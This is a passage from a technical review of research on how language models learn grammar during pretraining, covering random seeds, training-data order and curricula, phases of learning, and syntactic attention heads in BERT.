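The checkpoint spacing is enough to explain this difference. In Pythia and GPT-2, the slow start ended before 100 million tokens. The GPT-2 checkpoints at steps 0, 10, 50 and 100 were early enough to show it. The first OLMo-2 checkpoint was at step 1,000. OLMo-2 processes over four million tokens per step, so by then it had trained on about four billion tokens, some 40 times the 100 million by which the slow start had ended in the other models.

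The study tested OLMo-3 at step 0 and then not again until step 1,000, and it describes the model's learning as three phases in one place and two in another. Removing every Pythia checkpoint before step 1,000 would also hide Pythia's slow start.

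## The effect of the random seed and of shuffling the data

Two training runs that differ only in their seed go through similar phases at similar times, but the finished models disagree on many individual predictions. It is much less clear whether the disagreement comes from the starting weights or from the order of the training text, because few runs vary just one of the two, and the best-known set of such runs has a fault that became known only in October 2026.

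### What a seed changes

A computer's "random" numbers come from a formula, and the seed is its starting point, so the same seed always gives the same numbers. These numbers can determine the starting weights, the shuffling of the data, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step.

Most studies change the initial weights and the data order together, as Evanson and colleagues did with their 48 copies of GPT-2. This is the right test of whether a result would hold in an ordinary repeat of the training run. To find the cause of a difference between runs, though, researchers need some runs that change only the initial weights and others that change only the data order.

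Pythia's training code shuffles whole documents, joins them and cuts the result into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so a new seed also changes where the cuts fall. An article may fit within one sequence in one run but be split across two in another, which can separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore refer to "batch composition" instead of data order.

### Fifty runs of Pythia

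Van der Wal and colleagues trained Pythia models of five sizes with nine new seeds each. Together with the original runs, that makes ten runs per size and fifty in all.

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests of science and common sense was generally similar across seeds. Agreement between each run's answers and the original run's, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. With four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.7 means that two runs give the same answer about 78% of the time, and 0.5 means about 63%.

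The runs' answers therefore matched most closely before accuracy began to improve, at around step 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models start with the same wrong default answer. A shared preference for frequent words could produce this default, although they did not test that explanation.

They also compared each checkpoint with the final model from the same run. The kappa for this comparison was about 0.5 from step 1,000 to step 10,000 and then rose. So at step 10,000, a model agreed with a different run at the same step about as well as it agreed with its own final version.

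The only part of BLiMP tested was gender agreement ("herself" against "himself"), which the models began to learn between steps 100 and 1,000. The results therefore can't show whether models trained with different seeds learn grammatical contrasts in the same order.

Their probing results cover more of grammar. A probe is a small classifier that predicts, for example, a word's part of speech from a network's internal activity for that word. They used seven such tasks, including grammatical relations, names and sentiment. At all model sizes, the probes' scores began to improve at around step 1,000 and rose quickly until step 10,000, after which most levelled off.

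These curves were very similar across model sizes. The average correlation was 0.99 for the probes' scores, 0.98 for a measure of how efficiently the network encodes the information, and 0.94 for how much the probes changed from one checkpoint to the next.

These high correlations are weak evidence of a shared order. They compare models of different sizes rather than different seeds, and each one combines the curves for all seven tasks into one long list. If some tasks are harder at every size and most scores rise at around the same time, the correlation will be close to 1 even if the tasks improve in a somewhat different order.

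### Training maps

Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for phases in the weights themselves, using a hidden Markov model. This statistical model describes a process that is always in one of a few states, which can't be observed directly. Each state tends to produce certain measurements and has a fixed probability of changing into each of the others.

They described every checkpoint by 14 statistics, such as the average size of its weights and how much they vary, and put the statistics on a common scale. For each model size, they then fitted a hidden Markov model with five states to all ten runs. The fitting algorithm repeatedly estimates which state each checkpoint is in and adjusts the states to match. This gives a sequence of states for each run, called its training map.

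Nearly all runs moved through the five states in a straight line, without going back. The table gives the average step of each change of state:

| Parameters | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| 31 million | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160 million | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |
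| 410 million (eight runs) | 18,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 114,000 |

In the four smaller model sizes, the timing typically varied by less than 4,000 steps between seeds. In the largest, the timing of the first three changes varied by more than 20,000 steps, even after excluding two runs that went wrong.

The researchers chose five states for every model size so that they could compare the sizes, so the number of phases is not a finding. The timing may be similar because all runs of a given size follow the same learning-rate schedule, which affects the statistics that define the states.

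A model's weights can also change state without changing what the model can do. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, measured how far Pythia models drifted between steps 120,000 and 130,000. In the 410-million-parameter model, each doubling of the time since step 120,000 slightly more than doubled the squared distance the weights had moved, but increased the corresponding distance for the probabilities the model gave to texts by only about 11%.

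This is possible because many different sets of weights produce the same predictions. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the output. Most of the probing scores had levelled off by step 10,000, so the later changes in the training maps probably have little to do with learning grammar.

### Two runs that went wrong

Two of the ten largest models, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in their loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Their training maps show that both runs entered the third state too early, never made the usual transition to the fourth, and at some point returned to an earlier state. The maps became abnormal long before the models' test scores fell.

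Van der Wal and colleagues then tried to predict each run's final accuracy from the number of checkpoints it spent in each state. For the largest models, these counts explained 99% of the variance. They still explained 96% to 97% when the states came from a hidden Markov model fitted to the 31-, 70- or 160-million-parameter runs, but only 18% when it was fitted to the 14-million-parameter runs.

The 99% mostly reflects the difference between two failed runs and eight healthy ones. At the smaller sizes, where no runs failed, the maps explained between 3% and 75%. With only ten runs and four independent counts, even meaningless counts would explain 44% on average. The method is also of little use as an early warning, because it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict reliably.

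Failed runs can distort a comparison between seeds, and researchers handle them in different ways. Kishino and colleagues left out both of these runs. Michaelov and colleagues kept them in their study of n-gram phases but dropped a GPT-2 run with a known fault. Leaving out broken runs is reasonable, but any order the remaining runs share then applies only when training works.

### Convergence and divergence

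The most detailed comparison of seeds comes from Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They took five runs of each size from PolyPythias and compared the probabilities that the runs gave to every possible next word. Their measure is

convergence = −E[KL(p_θ, p_θ′)]

where θ and θ′ are two runs with different seeds, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and E is the average over pairs of runs and over contexts in the test text. Because of the minus sign, the measure falls further below zero as the runs move apart.

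They preferred this to a correlation because a correlation can be misleadingly low or high. Two untrained networks give nearly equal probabilities to all words, so their predictions are almost the same, but the tiny differences are random and the correlation is close to zero. Two models that both follow word frequency can have a correlation near 1 even if one is far more confident than the other.

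The runs went through four phases:

| Phase | Steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | up to about 16 | all runs still give every word a similar probability |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | all runs move towards word frequencies |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | runs begin to use context, but in different ways |
| Slow reconvergence | from 2,000 | runs gradually become more alike, at least in larger models |

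Larger models reconverged faster. The smallest ones never really did, and their runs ended about as far apart as they had started.

Fehlauer and colleagues used five seeds, including seed 3, which is one of the failed runs at the largest model size. Four of the ten possible pairs of runs at that size include it, so successful runs of the largest model may reconverge more than the published curve shows.

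The cause of the turn at step 2,000 is uncertain. Fehlauer and colleagues note that models also begin to make better use of long contexts at about that time, and suggest that the mechanism behind this may stabilise training. But Pythia's warm-up, the opening period in which updates to the weights gradually get larger, also ends at roughly step 2,000, and they acknowledge that it may affect their results. Training the same models with a longer or shorter warm-up would help separate the two explanations.

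Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same phases as on ordinary text when they limited the models to the two sentences of a BLiMP pair and compared how the runs divided the probability between them. They also found the last two phases in a set of BERT models with different seeds. The first two could not have shown up there because those models have no checkpoints between steps 0 and 20,000.

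### Function words and content words

The runs agreed much more on some kinds of word than on others. During the sharp-divergence phase, they moved apart more on content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) than on function words such as "the", "she", "of" and "must", and at the end of training they agreed more on function words. On rare words, the runs ended further apart than they were before training.

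Function words are also very common, so frequency could explain the difference. Fehlauer and colleagues fitted a regression with both frequency and part of speech, and reported that it supported their main results. Frequency had a clear effect of its own from about step 256.

Among content words, agreement between runs of the largest models increased during training for verbs but not for nouns. Among verbs, the runs agreed more on simple forms such as "walks" and "walked" than on "-ing" forms and past participles.

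This fits the idea that different runs learn much the same grammar, because function words and verb forms carry a lot of it, while nouns depend more on the topic. The evidence is only indirect, though, because a model can be very good at predicting that some form of "be" comes next and still predict "is" where "are" is correct.

### How runs can share phases and still disagree

All the runs get steadily better at predicting the same text while becoming less alike. To see how this can happen, suppose two models rely on word frequency and both give the right word a probability of 1/16 in each of two contexts. Their surprisal is 4 bits in each context, and their predictions are identical.

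The first model then learns the first context, raising the probability of the right word there to 1/2, and the second model does the same in the second context. Each model's average surprisal falls to 2.5 bits, but the average divergence between them rises from zero to about 0.85 bits, assuming the other words share the remaining probability in the same proportions as before. Once each model has learned the other context too, the average surprisal falls to 1 bit and the divergence returns to zero.

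These two models have the same average surprisal at every point in training, so a study that used only averages would find identical phases. Similarly, two models can learn the minimal-pair paradigms in the same order and still disagree about many individual sentences.

How closely models agree also depends on whether agreement is measured by correlation or by exact probabilities. The matched models that Michaelov and colleagues trained stayed highly correlated even during the steps when the Pythia runs diverged sharply. Both results can hold because models can rank words in nearly the same way and still give them quite different probabilities. This may also be why Chang and colleagues found such similar learning curves for single words across five runs.

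By the end of training, the differences between seeds are small compared with other differences between models. Kishino and colleagues found a divergence of about 0.1 bits per byte (a byte is roughly one letter of English text) between seven healthy runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. The divergence was 0.15 to 1.7 bits between Pythia models of different sizes, and typically 2.2 bits between random pairs of models from a large public collection. Two finished runs differ about as much as a single run changed over a thousand steps early in training, after the warm-up (0.05 to 0.1 bits).

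### Starting weights or data order?

PolyPythias includes six extra runs of the 160-million-parameter model that should separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the data order. Three "data-seed" runs should keep the original model's starting weights and change the data order, and three "weight-seed" runs should do the reverse.

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) were the first to compare the two effects, in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, and found that data order had a slightly larger effect than the initial weights. They measured how strongly each training text pushed a model towards its final weights, and tracked which topics had the most and least influence at each point in training. These patterns were highly consistent across runs with different initial weights and varied somewhat more across runs with different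 data orders.

Two months later, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) showed that the weight-seed runs were not actually trained from different random weights. Each of the three runs has its own random weights at step 0, but at step 1 they all have exactly the same weights as the original model. Something in the training process had replaced the new weights with the old ones.

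Tang and colleagues checked the data order by examining the list of numbers the network stores for each token, which hardly changes until that token occurs in the training text. The rare tokens whose numbers have hardly changed therefore help identify the text a model has processed so far. This check showed that the weight-seed runs also had the same data order as the original.

The only remaining difference was in the training algorithm's running average of recent adjustments, which still included one calculated at the first step from the discarded weights. Yet by the end of training, the weights of the weight-seed runs were about as far from the original model's as those of the data-seed runs were.

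Nishida and colleagues compared reshuffled runs with slightly perturbed copies of a single run, so their result can't show whether data order matters more than starting weights. They also studied the influence of training texts rather than grammar.

The data-seed runs are sound because they combine the original starting weights with new data orders. But those orders differ from the ones in the ordinary PolyPythias runs with the same seed numbers, although they should have matched according to the release. If they had matched, comparing the two sets of runs would have been another way to isolate the effect of the starting weights.

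### Even the same seed gives a different model

Tang and colleagues retrained the model with new starting weights and the original data order. They also repeated the original run with the same starting weights and data order, but on 8 graphics processors instead of 32. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total, and these differences can build up over 143,000 steps.

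The models were compared using an effect called subliminal learning. One model was trained to favour a particular animal and then generated lists of numbers, and a second model was trained on those numbers. The second model often picks up the preference, especially if it started as a copy of the first. The preference passed between the original and its repeat only about as strongly as between models with the same starting weights but different data orders.

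At least by this measure, then, a tiny disturbance can grow until it has about as large an effect as reshuffling all the text, so it is hard to learn much from the distance between two finished models. It is more useful to test whether changing the initial weights or the data order shifts when models learn something by more than an exact repeat does.

Differences in software can matter more than the seed. In another repeat, which used a newer version of the training code, subliminal learning developed quite differently than in the other runs. Tang and colleagues later found that the newer version keeps the weight changes larger through the second half of training.

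### What this means for the order of grammar

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have ranked grammatical contrasts by acquisition time in runs that vary only the starting weights or only the data order. The closest evidence comes from *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, whose five models have different starting weights but the same data order. It gives their accuracy at a single point, the checkpoint where each predicted new text best:

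| Contrast | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| "this sketch" / "this sketches" | 94.1% | 0.5 points |
| "only" / "even" before "ever" | 81.9% | 3.2 points |
| verb agreement after a relative clause | 73.6% | 2.5 points |
| "themselves" / "herself" after a relative clause | 59.1% | 7.9 points |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" / "criticized Karen" | 55.4% | 8.7 points |

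The starting weights alone can make a large difference, but mainly on contrasts that the models had barely learned. A different seed would not plausibly make these models better at the last contrast than at the first, but the last two contrasts are only 3.7 points apart. If their scores vary independently, their order would reverse in more than a third of runs.

If acquisition times behave in the same way, models trained with different seeds should learn the same contrasts early but learn the hard ones in different orders. That would produce a high but imperfect rank correlation, like the 0.74 that Evanson and colleagues found.

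An overall BLiMP score hides most of this variation. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three 3-billion-parameter models that differed in both starting weights and data order had overall scores within 1.6 points of each other.

None of this shows how much data order matters for grammar. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites earlier work which found that data order and starting weights both affect the results of fine-tuning BERT on a specific task, but fine-tuning is much shorter than pre-training. For pre-training, the original 160-million-parameter Pythia and its three data-seed runs provide four models with the same starting weights and different data orders. Ranking the BLiMP paradigms in each would take fairly little compute. The study would also need to repeat one run exactly, to measure how much the ranking changes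 even with the same starting weights and data order.

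## The effect of changing the training text or its sequence

Reshuffling the training text is a weak test of whether its order matters, because every stretch of a well-shuffled text has about the same mix of words, topics and constructions. Stronger tests involve sorting the text, changing its content, or training the model on something else first. Such changes can make models learn faster or slower, and can determine which of two rules they end up learning. There is much less evidence on whether these changes affect the order in which models learn individual grammatical contrasts.

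### Sorting the training text

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri trained Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens each. They gave every model the same 2,048-token samples, shuffled for some models and sorted for others from the lowest to the highest score on some measure of vocabulary.

The verb-variation curriculum scores each sample by

VV = (number of different verbs) / √(total number of verbs)

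A sample with 100 verbs, 60 of them distinct, scores 6, and a sample without verbs scores 0. The frequency curriculum uses the average frequency of the words in a sample, on a logarithmic scale where a word that occurs once per million words scores 3 and one that occurs a thousand times per million scores 6. A third curriculum uses the average age at which people learn the words.

None of these curricula goes from simple to complex English. The frequency curriculum starts with the rarest words and gives anything missing from the word list a frequency of zero, so the model gets a lot of computer code early and most of its ordinary web pages late. The verb-variation curriculum starts with markup and lists and ends with text such as Spanish-English verb lists.

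On BLiMP, the differences were concentrated in a few contrasts. The verb-variation curriculum raised final accuracy by about 9 points, on average, on a contrast with question words, such as "Sue found the coat that Bill might wear" against "Sue found what Bill might wear the coat". The frequency curriculum lowered it by about 14 points on superlative quantifiers, as in "No guest ate fewer than two cakes" against "No guest ate at most two cakes". Both averages hide large differences between model sizes:

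| Parameters | Verb variation, question words | Frequency, superlative quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | +12.2 | −26.4 |
| 31 million | +18.7 | −0.5 |
| 70 million | +13.6 | −31.7 |
| 160 million | +1.2 | −14.8 |
| 410 million | −1.5 | +3.5 |

(Differences from the shuffled order, in percentage points.)

Neither effect is present in the largest of these models. Elgaar and Amiri suggest that varied verbs give a model early practice with the relevant sentence structures, and that starting with code delays its exposure to sentences with quantifiers. Their full results make both explanations doubtful. The age curriculum does not sort by verbs, yet it also raised the score on the question-word contrast by about 5 points. On superlative quantifiers, scores fell under all three curricula, by 14, 13 and 9 points.

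One possible reason is that all three comparisons use the same shuffled runs, so if one of those runs scored well by chance, every curriculum would look harmful. Another is that the sorted runs ended with odd text, such as keyword lists, just before the final test. The scores are also erratic. On a contrast involving "only", the frequency curriculum scored 34 points below the shuffled order at 70 million parameters and 17 points above it at 160 million.

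These are all final accuracies. Elgaar and Amiri plotted learning curves for the two contrasts in the table but did not rank any contrasts by acquisition time, so their study does not show whether sorting the text changes the order of acquisition. The orderings looked similar at 10 to 60 billion tokens, and later the loss of the small shuffled models rose again. A curriculum may therefore help a small model keep a skill rather than learn it sooner.

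They looked for phases using a five-state hidden Markov model, as van der Wal and colleagues had done for different seeds. The smallest models went through the same sequence of states under all four orderings but spent different amounts of time in each. As with the seeds, this is only weak evidence about grammar, because the states describe a model's weights.

Reversing the verb-variation order in a 31-million-parameter model removed much of that order's advantage, so the direction of sorting seems to matter. But that test measured the average score on eight general benchmarks, not BLiMP. Sorting also changes when the model trains on each source of text, and Elgaar and Amiri say they cannot separate this from the effect of difficulty. When they later compared verb-variation order with shuffling at a billion parameters, the differences were again smaller than in the small models.

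### Curricula in the BabyLM Challenge

Entrants to the BabyLM Challenge have tried curricula closer to a child's experience. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes one entry that tested six measures of linguistic complexity and did better than random order. Another entry sorted sentences by length and grammatical structure, and all its curricula did worse than random order.

A few entrants followed their models through training. In *On the effect of curriculum learning with developmental data for grammar acquisition*, Opper and colleagues (2023) ordered whole text collections from simple to complex and plotted grammar scores by training step, averaged over three seeds. Their curriculum beat the reverse order but was not significantly better than random sampling. They suspected that random sampling already supplied plenty of child-directed speech and film subtitles, the most useful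 text. With a different selection of texts, the curriculum had a small advantage on the original BLiMP tasks but not on a further set of tests.

*Too Much Information* (2023) compared models that differed only in data order. The curriculum model sometimes had lower loss, but the model without a curriculum eventually caught up, and the reversed-curriculum model had the lowest loss for long stretches. The BLiMP results showed no clear pattern in which phenomena benefited.

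One hint of a delayed effect comes from *Can training neural language models on a curriculum with developmentally plausible data* (2023). Its curriculum model at first did worse on almost every test than a random-order model that had trained on fewer examples. After further training on the full text, it did better on most grammar tests than a random-order model trained on the same number of examples, but it did not catch up on tests of word knowledge, such as irregular forms. The curriculum may have made later grammar learning easier, but these results give scores at only two points in training.

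### Formal logic before text

A more drastic change is to train the model first on data that is not language. Cheng and colleagues first trained one of their four models on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal derivations, in which each step follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. For example, the model must derive "Q or P" from "G implies Q", "F implies P" and "G or F". They then discarded the part of the network that stores the symbols, kept the rest, and trained it on 100 billion tokens of web text.

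The logic-first model reached an average of 80% on 17 simple tasks, such as forming plurals and extracting facts from a sentence, after 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model that started from random weights. It ended at 87.4%, and the other model ended at 77.3%. Their average scores on BLiMP, which tests grammar, stayed close throughout.

The two models learned the tasks in a fairly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Cheng and colleagues did not rank the BLiMP paradigms, so the models could have similar average scores on BLiMP but still learn its paradigms in different orders.

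### Changing how often the model gets relevant examples

The clearest evidence that the content of the training text controls the phases of learning comes from a task about facts. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model can answer by picking the country that occurs more often in its training text (here France), by always picking the first or the last one mentioned, or by comparing their areas.

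To find out which method a model was using, they fitted a logistic regression to its choices at each checkpoint:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = b₀ + b₁ log(count_A / count_B) + b₂ log(area_A / area_B)

A is the country mentioned first, and count_A is how often it has occurred in the training text so far. Every pair appeared in both orders, so b₀ measures a preference for a position rather than for a particular country. A term's importance is the drop in the regression's accuracy when that term is removed.

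Chan and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized models on natural text plus varying amounts of artificial text that stated the correct comparison:

| Share of comparison text | Phases |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | frequency, then position, which lasts to the end |
| 0.1% | frequency, then position, then the correct comparison from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | frequency, then the correct comparison within 1,000 steps |

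The frequency phase was almost identical in all of these runs, peaking at around step 200 and ending by step 1,000. To change it, Chan and colleagues had to change the frequencies themselves. When they selected text so that all countries occurred about equally often, the phase became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when they did the same to the artificial text. The models then also learned the correct comparison sooner.

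Because these experiments changed the training text directly, they show that its content can determine which phases occur and how long they last. However, the artificial sentences had exactly the same form as the test questions, so the models had direct practice. Selecting text with equal numbers of countries also changes its topics.

The same phases occurred in OLMo-2 models trained without any artificial text. At the earliest checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency was the strongest influence in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions that ask for the smaller or lower item. Choosing the more common name is usually wrong in those versions, so partial knowledge of the answers alone does not explain the result. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never got beyond the position phase when comparing countries by area. The models sometimes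 skipped a phase, but the phases that occurred mostly came in the same order.

Comparing countries does not test grammar, but the frequency phase resembles the early reliance on word frequency that researchers find in ordinary sentences. This makes it more relevant to grammar than the preference for the first or last name in a question, which has no obvious equivalent in a minimal pair.

### Speech and writing

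Differences between natural collections of text also affect learning. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models on four English collections of equal size: speech to children, conversations between adults, a mix of written texts, and Wikipedia. They trained each model for 20 passes through its text and averaged the results over five seeds.

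The verb meaning test used pairs of sentences such as "You can sit out here by me on the other stool" and the same sentence with "try" instead of "sit". The syntax test covered subject-verb agreement, including in sentences where another noun comes between the subject and the verb. For each model, the syntax test used words from that model's training text.

In all four collections, models did well on verbs before they did well on agreement. After one pass through the text, the models trained on speech to children scored almost 80% on verbs but below 60% on agreement. This gap stayed widest for speech to children. For the two written collections, agreement caught up after about three passes. The models trained on adult conversation started out like those trained on speech to children and ended up between them and the models trained on written text.

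This is compatible with the finding that models learn the form of "let alone" before its meaning, because the verb test requires much less understanding. Padovani and colleagues also trained models on text with the words of each sentence in random order. When the text was speech to children, shuffling lowered final accuracy on verbs from 92.9% to about 80%. A model can therefore reach about 80% just by learning which words occur together, and the normal model was roughly at that level after its first pass through the text. The early lead in "meaning" may be largely a lead in word association, which would fit Choshen and colleagues' evidence that a network uses the preceding words before it uses their order.

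The size of the gap also depends on the tests. The verb sentences came from each collection, so they differed between models, and the agreement test covered only one part of syntax. Still, Padovani and colleagues found similar overall patterns with BLiMP and another grammar benchmark, so the difference between speech and writing is probably real.

### When the text fits more than one rule

Training text can be compatible with several grammar rules, and the model may then learn the wrong one. English questions are a standard example. To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, one can move the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or the auxiliary verb of the main clause (the hierarchical rule). Both give "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

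The two rules turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into different questions. The linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", and the hierarchical rule gives the correct "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers on questions that all fit both rules, then tested them on sentences where the rules differ. A model scores 100% on this test if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it follows the linear rule. The researchers also trained most models to copy ordinary statements, and varied these statements between versions of the training data. They trained models with 50 random seeds on each version.

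None of the 50 seeds produced a model that learned the hierarchical rule when the training text had no statements, or only statements where any extra clause came at the end. The models strongly favoured the rule when the training text included centre-embedded statements, where a clause comes between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". These statements never showed the models how to form a question, so the models must have used something they learned about sentence structure from the statements when forming questions.

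When the statements were a mixture, many runs never settled on a rule. Qin and colleagues measured this instability by the average change in test accuracy between neighbouring checkpoints, which were 2,000 steps apart:

TV = (1/T) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_{t−1}|

Here T is the number of checkpoints. A run that stays at 100% has a TV of 0, and a run that swings between 20% and 80% at every checkpoint has a TV of 0.6. The runs that became stable ended near 100% or 0%. With some mixtures, such as one where 10% of the statements had no centre-embedded clause, some stable runs followed one rule and some followed the other, despite having the same training data. The seed changed both the starting weights and the data order, so either could have affected which rule a run followed.

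The number of different sentence structures among the centre-embedded statements also affected what the models learned. With fewer than 5, models memorised those structures and did not apply a rule to new ones. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the models reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

These experiments also show that the training text affects whether a model learns the simple, linear rule first. On the original training data, which mixes both kinds of statement, every run first fell to 0% on the test, meaning it had adopted the linear rule. Some runs then moved towards the hierarchical rule. But Qin and colleagues report that when the two kinds of statement do not compete, a model adopts one rule or the other immediately, so it can learn the hierarchical rule without first learning the linear one.

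The vocabulary had only 72 words, and real text is far more varied. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) later found a similar split in a larger model. They took a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer, and continued training on news mixed with multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds per mixture. With 5% questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above chance, and with more than 20%, all were in the higher group. A model three times as large had no such split at 10%.

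The runs near zero had failed to learn the answer format, which is not a grammatical skill. But Zhao and colleagues report that runs with different seeds also differ in this way on grammatical generalisation. If half the runs have learned a rule and half have not, an average accuracy of 50% does not match the accuracy of any single run.

Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, tried a similar experiment with natural text. They removed deeply nested sentences and sentences with a noun phrase between the subject and its verb from Wikipedia text, since these show that a verb agrees with its subject and not with the nearest noun. They trained one model on the filtered text and another on an equal mix of filtered text and sentences containing this evidence. They then froze the transformer layers of both models and continued training on filtered English text.

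The model with the earlier evidence scored 61.5% on difficult agreement sentences, against 56.0% for the other. When the first text was in German, Russian or Japanese, the evidence raised the English score by less than two points. So evidence for the hierarchical rule helps in natural text, but far less than in the artificial task, where it caused a near-total switch. One reason may be that 50 million tokens is very little text, and neither model had learned the rule well. The study gives only final scores, so it does not show whether the evidence affected how early the models learned agreement.

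### Which features of the order changed

Timing was the easiest feature to change, while the sequence of broad stages was more stable. Sorting the text did not produce a new sequence of weight states, and none of the four text collections reversed the order in which models learned verb choice and agreement.

This stability probably depends on two properties of nearly all natural text: it has a few very common words and many rare ones, and it mixes simple sentences with complex ones. The frequency phase almost disappeared when researchers removed the imbalance in word frequency, and the shift from a linear to a hierarchical rule almost disappeared when they removed the mix of simple and complex sentences. Similar stages in models trained on different natural texts are therefore weak evidence that the stages come from the network alone.

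Changing the text also affected whether models reached the last stage. This makes it hard to claim a single order of acquisition, because a rule that only some runs learn has no fixed place in the order.

There is little evidence on whether changing the training text or its sequence affects the order in which models learn individual grammatical contrasts. The curriculum experiments changed the final scores on a few contrasts, mainly in small models, but a lower final score does not mean that a model learned the contrast later. Researchers could answer the question by recording full learning curves for all 67 BLiMP paradigms under each ordering and training several shuffled runs to measure how much the learning order varies by chance.

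## Changes inside the network when grammar is learned

Chen and colleagues blocked an early stage of learning in BERT to test whether a later stage depends on it. They found that a particular pattern of attention appears just before grammar scores rise, and that the scores stay lower if training suppresses the pattern. This is probably the best causal evidence about stages in grammar learning, but it links grammar to a mechanism inside the network rather than linking one grammatical skill to another.

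### Attention heads that follow syntax

A transformer's attention works through many parallel units, called heads. BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and every head calculates its own attention weights. In a trained BERT, some heads specialise in one grammatical relation. For example, one head might connect adjectives to their nouns, and another verbs to their objects.

Chen and colleagues measured this by comparing attention with dependency parses, which link every word except the main one to a "parent" that it depends on. In "Old cats annoy Tim", the parent of "old" is "cats", and the parent of both "cats" and "Tim" is "annoy". A head's guess for the parent of word i is the word with the strongest attention link to it in either direction:

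guess(i) = argmax_j max(α_ij, α_ji)

Here α_ij is the weight that the head gives to word j when it processes word i. For each type of relation, the method uses the most accurate head. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words that this head links to the correct parent. If the best heads for adjectives and subjects give the correct links in this sentence, but the best head for objects wrongly links "Tim" to "cats", the UAS is 2/3.

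The method uses the correct parse to decide which head to consult for each word. A high UAS therefore shows that grammatical relations are visible somewhere in the attention weights, but not that the rest of the network uses them.

### A steep drop in the loss

Chen and colleagues trained BERT with three seeds, and in every run the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, or roughly 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens. UAS jumped as the drop began and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began to rise soon afterwards, while the loss was still falling.

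They dated both changes with their break-point formula, which subtracts a curve's rise just before a step from its rise just after. Suppose UAS is 20% at step 15,000, 22% at step 20,000, 48% at step 25,000 and 50% at step 30,000. With a window of 5,000 steps, the formula gives 26 − 2 = 24 points at step 20,000 and 2 − 26 = −24 points at step 25,000, so the break is at step 20,000. The formula returns a break even for a smooth curve, so one still has to check the curve itself for a sudden change.

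The breaks here do seem to be real. They remained when Chen and colleagues replaced accuracy with continuous measures, such as the relative probability of the grammatical sentence, and also when they plotted the results against how far the weights had moved instead of the number of steps. The warm-up had ended at step 10,000, so it is unlikely to be the cause.

Accuracy on most BLiMP contrasts improved clearly at the second break, but on some it fell at the first. The average therefore hides some variation between contrasts, and the experiment doesn't rank them by when the models learned them.

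### Suppressing syntactic attention

The sequence alone doesn't show that syntactic attention causes the improvement in grammar. Among 25 fully trained BERT models with different seeds, UAS did not correlate with BLiMP accuracy at all. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the training objective:

loss = prediction loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

For each related pair, the second term uses the strongest attention that any head gives in each direction. A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. The results are averages over three seeds:

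| Attention to related words | Loss, step 100,000 | BLiMP | Loss, step 300,000 | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Penalised for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

With the penalty on throughout training, neither UAS nor BLiMP showed a clear break, and BLiMP accuracy stayed well below normal. Worse word prediction alone does not explain the low accuracy, because these models had almost the same loss at step 300,000 as the normal models at step 100,000 but scored 12 points lower on BLiMP. The standard errors on BLiMP are as large as five points, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

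Rewarding syntactic attention did not clearly help either. It made word prediction much worse and left BLiMP accuracy about the same. In those models, BLiMP accuracy also began rising sharply before UAS had levelled off. Chen and colleagues suggest that a network needs only a certain amount of syntactic attention before its grammar can improve. If all finished models have passed that point, this would also explain why UAS and BLiMP accuracy don't correlate across them.

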